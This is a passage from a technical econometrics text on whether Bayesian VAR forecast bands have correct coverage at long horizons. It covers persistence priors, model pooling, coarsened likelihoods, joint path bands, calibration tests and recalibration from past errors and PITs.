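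With 120 months of data, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.03, so the data can hardly answer the question. Point forecasts give some guidance. Carriero and colleagues found that models in levels had errors about 11% larger on average than models in growth rates, which were more accurate in 74% of comparisons. These results compare the centres of the bands but do not show which widths were right.

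### Persistence as an unknown

A forecaster can treat persistence as unknown and average over its possible values. Müller and Watson (2016) do this in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, which forecasts averages of a series over the next 10 to 75 years. In their main model, persistence depends on a parameter $d$ with a uniform prior from −0.4 to 1. The effects of shocks die out quickly at $d=0$, and the series is close to a random walk at $d=1$.

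For US growth in output per person since 1947, any value of $d$ from −0.4 to 0.2 fits reasonably well. Inflation is more persistent, with a best-fitting value of 0.65. The width and location of the 25-year forecast depend heavily on $d$. Müller and Watson conclude that much of the uncertainty about the forecast comes from not knowing how persistent the series is.

Averaging over $d$ gives correct coverage only on average over the prior. In their calculations for a horizon half as long as the sample, 90% Bayesian intervals covered 81% of outcomes at the least favourable value of $d$, and 67% intervals covered 55%. They then widened the intervals until coverage was at least 90% for every $d$, which raised average coverage to 93%. When they allowed for a wider family of persistence patterns, the worst-case coverage of these widened intervals was 84%. Intervals that also protected against that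 family had average coverage of 94%.

The shortfall at 24 months is probably smaller, because two years is only a twentieth of a 40-year sample. But the same reasoning applies to a VAR whose prior puts most of its weight on one degree of persistence.

### Tuning the prior for point accuracy

Forecasters often choose the prior tightness that gave the smallest past forecast errors. This can give long-horizon bands the wrong width, because their width is much more sensitive to the coefficients than their centre is.

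Suppose changes in inflation have an autocorrelation of 0.3, and a tight prior centred on zero pulls the estimate down to 0.15. The root mean squared error of the forecast level rises by 1.2% at one month and by less than 0.1% at 24 months. No realistic sample could detect the 24-month increase. But the model understates how much shocks accumulate. Its 24-month variance is 33.6, while the true error variance is 47.5, so its 90% band covers 83% of outcomes. Tight shrinkage towards zero in growth-rate models therefore tends to make long-horizon bands too narrow whenever the changes are positively autocorrelated.

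Carriero and colleagues also found that point forecasts were insensitive to tightness in real data. They compared a fixed tightness of 0.1 with the value that maximised the marginal likelihood, which was always 0.25 or 0.3, and the errors were almost identical on average. The marginal likelihood is also limited here because it equals the product of the model's one-step-ahead predictive densities, so it rewards accuracy one month ahead.

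Shrinkage also biases forecasts while reducing the variance of their errors. About half of the 18 series had significantly biased forecasts at nearly all horizons, although Carriero and colleagues describe the average bias as quite limited. Least squares and intercept correction, which adjusts each forecast for recent errors, both reduced the bias but raised the root mean squared error. A forecaster who minimises that error will therefore accept some bias, which will carry over to the band.

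*Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* offers a criterion that chooses shrinkage and lag length together for a given forecasting task. It estimates the forecasts' expected loss and allows for dynamic misspecification of the VAR. This removes the emphasis on one-month-ahead forecasts, but a criterion based on expected loss does not guarantee that the forecast bands have correct coverage.

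### Steady-state priors

In an ordinary VAR the long-run mean is implicit. It equals $(I - A_1 - \dots - A_p)^{-1}c$, so a loose prior on the intercepts can imply absurd means for persistent series. A steady-state prior avoids this by writing the model in deviations from the mean $\mu$,

$$y_t - \mu = A_1(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \dots + A_p(y_{t-p} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t,$$

and putting a prior directly on $\mu$. A central bank might centre the prior for inflation on its target. According to Gustafsson and Villani (2025) in *Variational inference for steady-state BVARs*, many studies have found that this substantially improves forecasts, and central banks use the model routinely.

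The forecaster has to supply a prior mean and variance for every series. *A Flexible Mixed-Frequency Vector Autoregression with a Steady-State Prior* (2019) notes that this is fairly easy for inflation, output growth or unemployment, but harder for series on which earlier research gives no guidance. It describes a hierarchical version by Dimitrios Louzis that needs only the prior means, because means are much easier to choose than variances.

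Those variances affect coverage. In the inflation example with a slope of 0.9 and 120 months of data, the 24-month forecast has a standard deviation of 0.97 if we have no prior information on the mean and ignore uncertainty about the slope. A prior centred on 2% with a standard deviation of 0.25 points reduces this to 0.93, which makes the band only 4% narrower. The tight prior improves the point forecast if it is right. If the true mean is 3%, however, it pulls the estimate of the mean about 0.7 points too low, and the 90% band covers 83% of outcomes.

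The standard model also keeps the mean constant over the forecast horizon. If the true mean drifts as a random walk with monthly steps of 0.2 points, and the forecaster knows its current value exactly, a band that ignores the drift covers 90% of outcomes at one month, 87% at 12 and 81% at 24. Letting the coefficients drift widens the band, but can widen it far too much, as it did at two years in the five-lag model of Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues.

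### The arithmetic of averaging models

If several models are plausible, the forecaster can average their predictive distributions. Let model $k$ have weight $w_k$, forecast mean $m_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, and let $\bar m$ be the weighted average of the means. The average distribution, or linear pool, has variance

$$\sum_k w_k \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k (m_k - \bar m)^2.$$

The first sum is the average variance within the models, and the second is the variance between their means. If two equally weighted models each have a variance of 1, and their means are 0.75 and −0.75, the pooled variance is $1 + 0.75^2 = 1.56$. The pooled standard deviation is 1.25, so the pooled band is about 25% wider than either model's band.

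If one of the two models is right but the forecaster doesn't know which, a 90% band from the wrong one covers only 56% of outcomes. The pooled band covers 90% in either case. The variance that comes from differences between the models' forecasts usually grows with the horizon, because models that agree about next month can have quite different long-run means.

How much of this extra width remains depends on the weights. Bayesian model averaging weights models by their posterior probabilities, which are proportional to their marginal likelihoods if the models are equally likely in advance. A difference of 4.6 in the log marginal likelihood gives weights of 99% and 1%, which reduces the variance in the example from 1.56 to 1.02. Differences of that size are common in long samples, even between models that forecast almost equally well. The weights then concentrate on one model, which may be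 wrong, just as the posterior concentrates on one parameter value. The weights also depend on how well each model forecast one step ahead, whereas the disagreement between models matters most at 24 months.

### Why a pool of good forecasts is too wide

Pooling has the opposite problem when the forecasts are already calibrated. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove that a linear pool of distinct calibrated forecasts is always too dispersed. The PIT of each calibrated forecast has variance 1/12. The pool's PIT is a weighted average of these PITs, so its variance is below 1/12 unless they are perfectly correlated, which is impossible when the forecasts differ. The pool's PITs therefore bunch in the middle.

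Suppose the outcome is the sum of three independent standard normal variables. One forecaster observes the first variable and another observes the second. Each correctly reports a normal distribution with variance 2, centred on the observed value. Their equal-weight pool has an average variance of 2.5, because the disagreement between the two centres adds 0.5. The error of its mean has a variance of only 1.5, because averaging the centres cancels part of the forecasters' errors. The pool is therefore too wide, and its 90% band covers about 96% of outcomes.

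*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends this decomposition to a broad class of proper scoring rules. The pool's score is better than the average score of its members by the amount the members disagree. How much too wide a pool of calibrated forecasts is also depends on this disagreement.

The extra width helps if the individual bands are too narrow. If both forecasters in the example report standard deviations 25% too small, their own 90% bands cover 78% of outcomes and the pooled band covers about 89%. Gneiting and Ranjan argue that such overconfidence helps explain why linear pools do so well in practice.

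Two adjustments address pools that are too wide or too narrow. A spread-adjusted pool rescales each member's distribution around its own centre before averaging. A beta-transformed pool passes the pooled cumulative probabilities through a beta distribution function, which can push them away from 0.5 and so sharpen the forecast. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) presents both as responses to the linear pool's poor calibration. Both need past forecasts to set their parameters, and few independent forecasts are available at 24 months.

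### A comparison on US output and inflation

Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014) tested averages against single models in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*. They used quarterly data from 1959 to 2010, estimated every model on a rolling window of 40 quarters, and forecast one quarter and one year ahead with normal or nearly normal distributions. The single models included an autoregression, 31 regressions that each added one predictor (such as an interest rate or a measure of money), a factor model, and a Bayesian VAR with more than thirty series. The averages included an equal-weight average and a Bayesian average of the single-predictor forecasts.

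They applied ten checks to the PITs or their normal scores, covering uniformity, serial correlation, stability over time and the shape of the distribution. At the one-year horizon they split the forecasts into four series without overlap and corrected for the number of tests. The table shows how many of the ten checks rejected calibration at the 5% level.

| Model | Output, 1 quarter | Output, 1 year | Inflation, 1 quarter | Inflation, 1 year |
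|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Bayesian average | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Autoregression | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Factor model | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Bayesian VAR | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

The averages did best overall, with no rejections for the equal-weight average of one-year output forecasts or the Bayesian average of one-quarter inflation forecasts. The gain over the individual regressions was clearest for output one quarter ahead, where only 2 of the 31 single-predictor models passed Berkowitz's test of the mean and variance, but their average passed. One would expect this from Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem if the individual bands were too narrow, as plug-in bands from 40 observations tend to be. However, a Bayesian average over models with many predictors at once failed at least eight checks in every column.

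The lack of rejections at one year is weaker evidence of good calibration than it appears. Each of the four series has only about 40 forecasts, and the correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below 1.25% to reject calibration, so moderately overconfident bands would often pass.

The Bayesian VAR's one-quarter distributions were, unusually, too wide, with PITs bunched in the middle. Rossi and Sekhposyan set the variance of each equation's shocks to the sample variance of the series itself, which exceeds the variance of the forecast errors whenever the model has any predictive power. That choice probably explains much of the excess width, so the result is weak evidence about VARs that estimate the shock variance from the residuals. Grob and colleagues estimated it that way and found bands that were too narrow.

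### Weakening the likelihood

A forecaster who suspects misspecification but can't say where it lies can make the posterior less certain. The coarsened Bayesian VAR of Huber and colleagues raises the likelihood to a power $\varphi$ between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

$$p(\theta \mid y_{1:T}) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid \theta, y_{1:t-1})^{\varphi}.$$

This is equivalent to reducing the sample from $T$ observations to $\varphi T$. Each equation has its own learning rate, because some series may fit the model worse than others. The SafeBayes algorithm chooses each rate.

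1. Take a grid of learning rates from 0.05 to 1.
2. For each value, set the prior's tightness by maximising the coarsened marginal likelihood.
3. Move through the sample month by month, estimate the equation on the data so far, and record the log score of the forecast for the next month.
4. Keep the learning rate with the best total score.

The method widens the band by increasing the uncertainty about the parameters, which matters most at long horizons. It hardly changes the estimated size of the shocks. Suppose the AR(1) has a slope of 0.95 and a shock variance of 1, with 120 months of data, a forecast origin two standard deviations above the mean and no prior information. A learning rate of 0.5 then doubles the variance that comes from uncertainty about the slope and the mean. The forecast standard deviation rises by 2% at one month (from 1.02 to 1.04), 11% at 12 months (from 3.09 to 3.43)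 and 13% at 24 months (from 3.59 to 4.04).

Coarsening doesn't correct the misspecification. If the learning rate stays fixed, the effective sample $\varphi T$ still grows with the data, and the posterior still settles on the parameter values that fit best under the wrong model. The earlier version of the paper, by Huber and Marcellino (2023), used a learning rate of $\alpha/(\alpha+T)$, which keeps the effective sample below $\alpha$ observations no matter how large $T$ is. In their simulated data with very fat-tailed shocks, the standard model's 5% to 95% bands for the response to a shock missed the true response, while the slightly wider coarsened bands contained it almost everywhere.

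In the 2025 version's simulations, coarsening generally improved the joint log score. The gains were larger at longer horizons, and largest when the model left out variables that were in the true process. In small, correctly specified models, coarsening made one-year forecasts slightly worse. The learning rate is a poor measure of misspecification. With 500 simulated observations, it averaged about 0.44 when the shocks had very fat tails and only about 0.57 when they were nearly normal.

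Huber and colleagues also forecast US unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate from 2000 to 2023 with models of 3, 9 and 27 series. One year ahead, coarsening reduced the mean squared error for unemployment and the funds rate by 7% to 22%. For inflation, the effect ranged from a 5% reduction to a 20% increase, with the increase of 20% in the largest model. Yet that model's log score for inflation improved, so coarsening must have improved the width or shape of the forecast distribution even though it made the centre less accurate.

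The size of the log score gains is harder to interpret. The standard 27-series model has an average score of −608 for the funds rate one year ahead, with a mean squared error of 0.38. With that error, a normal forecast with a constant standard deviation would score this badly only if the standard deviation were about 0.02, which is implausibly small. Huber and colleagues report no coverage rates and no forecasts beyond one year, so it remains unknown whether coarsened 24-month bands contain the outcome as often as they should.

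## Coverage of whole forecast paths

Even when each monthly band in a two-year inflation forecast has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, the chance that inflation stays inside all 24 bands is much lower. Charts show the bands as a single shape, so many readers will think inflation has a 90% chance of staying inside for the whole two years. Those readers will find even correct bands overconfident.

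### Twenty-four claims or one

Pointwise coverage is the probability that the outcome at one horizon falls inside its band. Joint coverage is the probability that the outcomes at all horizons fall inside their bands, so it can't exceed the lowest pointwise coverage.

If the errors at the 24 horizons were independent, the chance that a path stays inside every 90% band would be $0.9^{24}$, or 8%. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 90%, because a path would either stay inside every band or miss them all. The actual chance lies in between because forecast errors are partly correlated. The errors at months 12 and 13, for example, share 12 months of shocks.

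| Errors across horizons | Chance that the whole path stays inside the 90% bands |
|---|---|
| Independent | 8% |
| AR(1) with a slope of 0.95 | 47% |
| Random walk | 56% |
| Perfectly correlated | 90% |

The two middle rows assume normal shocks and known parameters. Parameter uncertainty would probably raise their values a little, because an error in a coefficient pushes the forecasts for many months in the same direction.

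With 240 calibrated forecasts of a random walk, about 216 outcomes should fall inside the 90% band at each horizon, but only about 134 complete paths should stay inside it. Testing the share of complete paths against 90% would therefore reject a calibrated model.

The kind of coverage that matters depends on the decision. A finance ministry that links a payment to inflation in month 12 needs the pointwise band for that month. A central bank that wants to know whether inflation will stay near its target throughout the forecast period needs a probability for the whole path. It can often estimate this without bands, by counting the simulated paths that stay near the target. Akram, Binning and Maih (2016), in *Joint Prediction Bands for Macroeconomic Risk Management*, estimated the probability that US interest rates would stay above 1% from the second quarter of 2016 to the first quarter of 2018.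 Of their 200,000 simulated paths, 60,581 did so, or 30%.

### Joint bands from simulated paths

The simulation that produces ordinary bands already generates whole paths, so a joint band needs no further modelling. The sup-t method finds one multiplier and applies it at every horizon:

1. Compute the mean $m_h$ and standard deviation $s_h$ of the simulated values at each horizon $h$.
2. For each path $i$, find its largest standardized deviation from the mean, $d_i = \max_h |y_{i,h} - m_h|/s_h$.
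3. Sort these distances. With 10,000 paths, the 9,000th is the multiplier $c$ for a 90% band.
4. Draw the band from $m_h - c\,s_h$ to $m_h + c\,s_h$ at every horizon.

By construction, 90% of the simulated paths lie entirely inside the band. A path whose largest deviation from the mean is 2.6 standard deviations, in month 3, has a distance of 2.6 even if it ends close to the mean in month 24. It counts as outside the band if $c$ is less than 2.6.

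The Bayesian version that José Luis Montiel Olea and Mikkel Plagborg-Møller proposed in 2019 uses quantiles instead of standard deviations. It widens all the pointwise bands together, from the 5% and 95% quantiles towards, say, the 1% and 99% quantiles, until 90% of the paths lie entirely inside them. The resulting band can be asymmetric if the forecast distribution is skewed.

For a random walk over 24 months, $c$ is about 2.42, compared with 1.645 for a pointwise band, so the joint band is 47% wider at every horizon. The Bonferroni method is simpler and needs no information about correlation. It gives each of the 24 bands a coverage of $1 - 0.1/24$, or 99.6%, which requires a multiplier of 2.87. If monthly shocks to inflation have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the bands extend this far on each side of the forecast:

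| Month | Pointwise | Sup-t | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

*Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) warns that the coverage of Bonferroni bands is far above its nominal level when forecast errors are correlated across horizons, as they are here.

A joint band is too wide for a reader interested in only one month. The sup-t band in the example covers 98% of outcomes at each horizon, so it would look badly underconfident in the hit counts described earlier. Forecasters therefore have to state on a published chart which kind of coverage its bands have.

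### Ranking paths by distance

Akram and colleagues use a closely related method that Dag Kolsrud developed in 2015. It ranks the simulated paths by the same distance $d_i$, keeps the 90% with the smallest distances, and draws the band through the highest and lowest values of these paths at each horizon. To cover several variables at once, it takes the largest deviation over all variables as well as all horizons.

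Akram and colleagues compared joint bands with an ordinary fan chart for the US economy over the five years from mid-2015. Their small structural model allows interest rates to get stuck near zero, which gives its interest rate forecast two peaks, so methods that assume normally distributed forecasts would not suit it. The joint bands were substantially wider. They also drew one simulated path on both charts. It stayed inside the 10% joint band throughout, which makes it one of the most central paths, but on the ordinary chart it crossed every band and sometimes left the 68% one, so a reader might have dismissed it as implausible.

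The distances can also rank policy scenarios. Holding the interest rate at 4% for eight quarters gave a path with a distance of 3.06, at the 54th percentile of the simulated paths. Holding it at 6% gave a distance of 4.17, at the 87th percentile. Of the model's own simulated paths, 46% deviated by more than 3.06 standard deviations somewhere on the chart, although a deviation that large would be unusual in a single forecast.

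This comparison has one forecast origin and uses no outcomes, so it shows how wide the bands are but not how often they contain the outcomes. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) points out that joint bands, like pointwise bands, guarantee coverage only if the model is right. Akram and colleagues thought that the joint bands might be wider than users want, and showed how to narrow them by reweighting the paths until inflation and interest rates had a quarter of their simulated variance. They chose that target as an illustration. Narrowing a band this way improves its calibration only if the forecaster has good reason to expect the smaller variance.

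### Simulation evidence on the extra width

Yambolov (2024), in *How to Conduct Joint Bayesian Inference in VAR models?*, measured joint coverage for impulse responses, which trace the effect of a shock over time. He generated 5,000 artificial data sets from each of four VARs in the macroeconomic literature, drawing the true parameters from the same prior used in the analysis. This made pointwise coverage correct by construction, and it came out at 89% to 90%. The table shows how often 90% bands contained a variable's whole response over 20 quarters (36 months in one model).

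| Band | Coverage of the whole response | Extra width over pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 64–75% | none |
| Sup-t | 89–91% | 18–41% |
| Ranking by largest deviation | 89–90% | 15–40% |
| Bonferroni | 97–99% | 40–92% |

Pointwise bands contained the responses of all variables at once 36% to 56% of the time. Bands built by ranking paths by total deviation instead of largest deviation covered 92% to 95% of single-variable responses. A path with a small total deviation can still have one large spike, and the band must be wider to include it.

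Forecast paths are probably harder to cover than these responses. A response depends only on the parameters, so it is smooth, whereas a forecast path receives a new shock every month, so it has more chances to leave the band. This fits the lower figures of 47% for the AR(1) and 56% for the random walk. Yambolov also applied joint bands to forecasts of US and euro area inflation and output growth from 2010 to 2019, and concluded that they can summarize forecast uncertainty effectively. However, ten years of data contain few separate two-year paths.

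### Testing a joint distribution

Counting how many paths stayed inside a joint band tests only that band. Testing the whole joint distribution is harder than testing the distribution of a single variable. With one variable, the PIT is uniform when the forecast is perfect, but the joint cumulative distribution function evaluated at several outcomes is not.

*Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle, 2023) avoids this problem by reducing the vector of outcomes to one number, its score under a proper scoring rule. It then tests whether the forecast scored as well as its own distribution implies it should have. The steps below use scores for which lower is better.

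1. At each forecast origin, draw many vectors $X$ from the forecast distribution $F$.
2. Compute the score $S(F, X)$ of each draw, as if it were the outcome, and the score $S(F, Y)$ of the actual outcome $Y$.
3. Record $U$, the share of draws that scored no higher than the actual outcome.
4. Test whether the values of $U$ across origins are uniform, using Knüppel's raw-moments test to allow for overlap.

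They call this the generalized Box transform test. A simpler version, the entropy test, records the difference

$$D = S(F, Y) - E_F[S(F, X)]$$

and uses a t-test, with standard errors robust to autocorrelation, to check whether it averages zero. A positive average means that the forecasts did worse than they implied, which is overconfidence.

The log score requires a formula for the joint density. The energy score needs only simulated draws:

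$$ES = E\|X - Y\| - \tfrac12 E\|X - X'\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary distance between two vectors and $X'$ is a second independent draw. With one variable it is the CRPS.

In one of their examples, the forecast for two correlated normal variables has half the true variance. Under the log score, $D$ then averages 1, and 32% of the values of $U$ fall in the top tenth.

Testing several variables together can add a lot of power. In simulations with 200 one-step forecasts and true standard deviations 10% larger than forecast, the Box transform test with the log score detected the error 51% of the time with two variables and almost always with ten. With the energy score, the detection rates were 45% and 93%. Power fell in short samples with overlapping forecasts. With 50 four-step forecasts whose variances were 20% too large, the log score version rejected only 14% of the time, compared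 with 68% for the entropy test. None of the simulations went beyond four steps.

### Growth, inflation and interest rates together

Knüppel and colleagues applied the tests to quarterly VAR forecasts of US output growth, inflation and the three-month interest rate from late 1965 to 2021. One VAR had drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility, and the other kept its coefficients and volatility nearly constant. They tested the forecasts of the three variables jointly at each horizon, from the current quarter to four quarters ahead.

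The Box transform test rejected the constant model at every horizon, with p-values of at most 1.2%, whether or not the sample included the pandemic. The entropy test never rejected it. The model was overconfident before the mid-1980s and underconfident during the Great Moderation, and these errors cancelled in the average. A plot of $D$ or $U$ over time shows the switch, so it is useful to draw one alongside the test.

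For the model with drifting coefficients and volatility, neither test rejected calibration before the pandemic. With 2020 and 2021 included, only one of 20 p-values fell below 5%. These results favour stochastic volatility up to a year ahead, although the evidence is weakened by the tests' low power when forecasts overlap.

This application covers several variables at one horizon, but the same steps would work for one variable at 24 horizons, with the simulated paths as the draws. The choice of score matters. For a random walk with normal shocks, the log score of a path depends only on the sum of the squared monthly changes, so it mainly tests the size of the monthly shocks. Suppose inflation drifts up each month by 0.2 standard deviations of its monthly shock, and the forecaster assumes no drift. The 24-month band then covers only 74% of outcomes, but the share of $U$ values in the top tenth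 rises only from 10% to about 13%, a difference that would be very hard to detect. The energy score would probably be more sensitive to the drift, because it measures distances between levels, and the later months contribute most to those distances.

### The Bank of England's fan charts as paths

Outsiders usually lack the information to test a central bank's forecast chart as a whole path. The Bank of England, for example, publishes the distribution of its forecast at each horizon but not the correlations between horizons. A chapter that Mantoan wrote with Ana Galvão and James Mitchell, in *Combining, Evaluating and Constraining Predictive Distributions* (Mantoan, 2021), develops tests that can be used with or without those correlations.

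If the correlations are known, the examiner can split the joint density of a path into a chain,

$$f(y_1, \dots, y_H) = f(y_1)\, f(y_2 \mid y_1) \cdots f(y_H \mid y_{H-1}, \dots, y_1),$$

and compute a PIT for each link. The links of a calibrated path have independent PITs, unlike the ordinary forecasts for successive horizons, so the examiner can stack them and test for uniformity.

If only the separate distributions for each horizon are available, the examiner can stack the ordinary PITs or use a "sup" test. The sup test computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov or Cramér–von Mises statistic at each horizon and takes the largest. Its critical value is the largest of the horizons' own bootstrap critical values. In principle this test rejects calibrated forecasts too often, because the critical value isn't adjusted for testing several horizons, but in Mantoan's simulations with four horizons it rejected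 them at about the right rate.

The application uses the Bank's fan charts from 2004 to early 2020, with 13 quarterly horizons and 52 forecast origins.

| Series | Each horizon separately | Whole chart |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Not rejected, except by Berkowitz's test | Not rejected by most tests |
| Output growth | Rejected at least at horizons 1 to 7 | Rejected by all sup tests, but not by some tests of stacked PITs |
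| Unemployment | Rejected | Rejected |

The inflation result is weak evidence of calibration, because the 52 forecast origins include only four that are 13 quarters apart. Even if all 52 forecasts were independent, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could fail to detect that 90% bands covered only 53% of outcomes. The chapter's PIT formula also has a density where it should have a cumulative probability. This is probably a misprint, but if the calculations used the printed formula, every result would be affected.

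The sup tests also check only whether the forecast for every horizon is calibrated, not the joint distribution, so a chart could pass even if its correlations between horizons were completely wrong. Mantoan inferred the missing correlations from how fast the Bank's bands widen, which amounts to treating each series as a random walk. This approximation centres each quarter's conditional distribution on the previous quarter's outcome, so it ignores any rise or fall that the Bank was forecasting. Testing the fan charts directly as paths would require the Bank to publish the correlations or a set of simulated paths.

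## Correcting bands that are too narrow

A forecaster who knows why a VAR's bands are too narrow can change the model, for example by letting volatility vary over time or by averaging several models. Often the cause is unclear, but the forecaster can still recalibrate the bands by using past forecasts and outcomes to set their width. This usually leaves the central forecast unchanged. Recalibration accounts for every source of error, including unidentified ones, but it assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. At 24 months, the record also contains very few independent errors.

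### Bands from historical errors

The simplest correction ignores the model's own variance.

1. Replay the past, as for a coverage test, and collect the 24-month forecast errors. At forecast origin $T$, the latest available error belongs to the forecast made at $T-24$.
2. Compute their RMSE.
3. Draw the 90% band from 1.645 RMSEs below the forecast to 1.645 RMSEs above it.
4. Repeat for every series and horizon.

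The Federal Reserve uses a version of this method for its interest rate committee's projections, as Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) explain in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*. It takes the past 20 years of forecasts from six sources, including its own staff, the Congressional Budget Office and two private surveys. It then averages the sources' RMSEs at each horizon and draws a band of one RMSE on each side of the committee's median projection. If errors are normal and unbiased, this band covers 68% of outcomes.

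The table gives the results for 1996 to 2015. For output growth and inflation, the two-year columns show the change over the second year.

| Series | RMSE, 1 year | RMSE, 2 years | Within one RMSE, 1 year | Within one RMSE, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1.75 | 2.20 | 71% | 63% |
| Unemployment | 0.80 | 1.49 | 76% | 83% |
| Inflation | 0.98 | 1.07 | 70% | 65% |
| Treasury bill rate | 1.40 | 1.94 | 83% | 80% |

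These shares are close to 68%, but they are weak evidence that the method works, because the RMSEs are calculated from the same errors that the bands are tested on. The comparison with 68% mainly tests whether the errors are roughly normally distributed. Reifschneider and Tulip add that their tests probably have little power in such a short, correlated sample.

Widening the band does not correct the bias in the Treasury bill forecasts. At both horizons, every outcome outside the band fell below it, because forecasters kept expecting higher interest rates than they got. Two years ahead, the average error was −0.89 percentage points, and this bias accounts for about a fifth of the mean squared error. The band is wide enough because the RMSE includes the bias, but it is off-centre. Reifschneider and Tulip do not shift the centre because forecasters should learn from such mistakes.

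Pooling six forecasters adds little information about the size of errors, because their errors have correlations of 0.85 to 0.98. At a correlation of 0.9, six forecasters provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. A VAR's own record also provides little information. Twenty years of 24-month forecasts of a random walk provide about as much information about the variance as 15 independent errors, so the RMSE has a standard error of about 18%. A nominal 90% band that is 18% too narrow covers 82% of outcomes, and one that is 18% too wide covers 95%. A forecaster can allow for this uncertainty on average by replacing the multiplier 1.645 with 1.75, the corresponding value for a Student t with 15 degrees of freedom.

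### Letting the error variance change

A fixed 20-year window reacts slowly when volatility changes. *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors* (Clark, McCracken and Mertens, 2017) takes the point forecasts as given and applies a stochastic volatility model to their errors.

Overlap is again the main obstacle, and Clark and colleagues avoid it by splitting each error into forecast revisions. Suppose the first-quarter forecast of third-quarter inflation is 2.0%. The forecaster raises it to 2.3% in the second quarter and 2.6% in the third, and the outcome is 3.0%. The original error of 1.0 is the sum of two revisions of 0.3 and a final error of 0.4. In general,

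$$e_{t,t+h} = e_{t+h,t+h} + \sum_{i=1}^{h} \mu_{t+h|t+i},$$

where $e_{t,t+h}$ is the error of the forecast made in quarter $t$ for quarter $t+h$, and $\mu_{t+h|t+i}$ is the revision made in quarter $t+i$. If forecasters use all available information, nobody can predict their revisions. The terms are then uncorrelated, and their expected variances add up to the variance of the error.

The method has four steps.

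1. Each quarter, collect the latest final error and the revisions to the forecasts for the current quarter and the next three.
2. Fit a model in which these five series are correlated and each has a log variance that follows a random walk.
3. Simulate the variances, final errors and revisions forward.
4. Add up the simulated terms for each horizon to get a distribution of errors, and centre it on the new forecast.

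Using the size of forecast revisions to adjust the bands has a large advantage at long horizons. The error of a 24-month forecast is known only after 24 months, but unusually large revisions show within a month or two that uncertainty has risen.

Clark and colleagues tested 68% bands around forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Their benchmark assumes a constant variance and estimates it from the latest 60 quarters of errors. The evaluation runs from 1984 to 2017 for the first three series in the table and from 1996 to 2017 for the other two.

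| Series | 1 quarter, constant | 1 quarter, changing | 4 quarters, constant | 4 quarters, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 79% | 72% | 80% | 70% |
| Unemployment | 83% | 75% | 87% | 64% |
| GDP price inflation | 79% | 73% | 80% | 71% |
| Consumer price inflation | 63% | 65% | 71% | 70% |
| Treasury bill rate | 88% | 80% | 78% | 52% |

Most of the constant-variance bands were too wide. Setting bands from past errors does not prevent miscalibration, because past errors carry the volatility of one period into the next. The changing-variance model brought coverage much closer to 68% in most cases and improved the continuous ranked probability score by 2% to 6% at four quarters. The results were less clear for the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, where the four-quarter bands for output growth covered 82% of outcomes with changing variance and 77% without.

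The Treasury bill bands were too narrow at four quarters, containing 52% of outcomes, although the shortfall is not statistically significant. An extended model that lets revisions be biased or predictable from earlier revisions raised coverage to 68%. But the extended model made the four-quarter density forecasts of both inflation measures worse than those of the constant-variance benchmark.

The same problem would arise with a misspecified VAR. If an upward revision tends to be followed by another, adding up the variances of the revisions understates the error, just as adding up one-month variances does. The model would also be much larger. A monthly VAR with 24-month forecasts has 24 series of revisions, so the covariance matrix of the volatility changes has 300 distinct entries, compared with 15 for the five series that Clark and colleagues use. They test horizons only up to four quarters.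 A later paper on the same survey, *Constructing Fan Charts from the Ragged Edge of SPF Forecasts* (Clark, Ganics and Mertens, 2024), extends the approach to arbitrary horizons and reports reliable coverage.

### Recalibrating with past PITs

Unlike the methods above, PIT-based recalibration keeps the VAR's predictive distribution and corrects its probabilities. If 12% of past outcomes fell below the forecasts' 5% quantiles, the forecaster relabels the 5% quantile as a 12% quantile.

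1. Compute the PITs of past 24-month forecasts.
2. Estimate their distribution function $G(r)$, the share of PITs at or below $r$.
3. If $F$ is the new forecast's distribution function, replace it with $G(F(y))$.
4. Take the ends of the 90% band from the original forecast at the probabilities $r$ where $G(r)$ is 0.05 and 0.95.

Suppose a normal 90% band covers only 77% of outcomes, and the forecast errors are normal and centred on zero. The band extends 1.645 predictive standard deviations on each side of its centre. A normal distribution has 77% of its probability within 1.20 standard deviations of its mean, so 1.645 predictive standard deviations equal 1.20 true ones. The true standard deviation is $1.645/1.20 = 1.37$ times the predictive one, so the band needs to be 1.37 times as wide. Multiplying the width by 90/77, the ratio of nominal to actual coverage, would raise coverage to only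 84%.

In terms of PITs, $G(r) = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(r)/1.37)$, which equals 0.95 at $r = 0.988$, so the corrected 90% band runs from the 1.2% to the 98.8% quantile of the original forecast. With 10,000 simulated paths, its ends are roughly the 120th and 9,880th sorted values instead of the 500th and 9,500th. For an inflation forecast with mean 2.5% and standard deviation 1.2 points, the band widens from 0.5–4.5% to −0.2–5.2%.

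The factor needed to widen a 90% band depends on the shape of the errors. If they followed a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, coverage of 77% would require a factor of 1.48. The factor also depends on the coverage rate, which is hard to measure. If 240 overlapping forecasts carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, the standard error of the 77% estimate is about 9 points. With normal errors, true coverage of 68% would require a factor of 1.65, while 86% would require 1.11.

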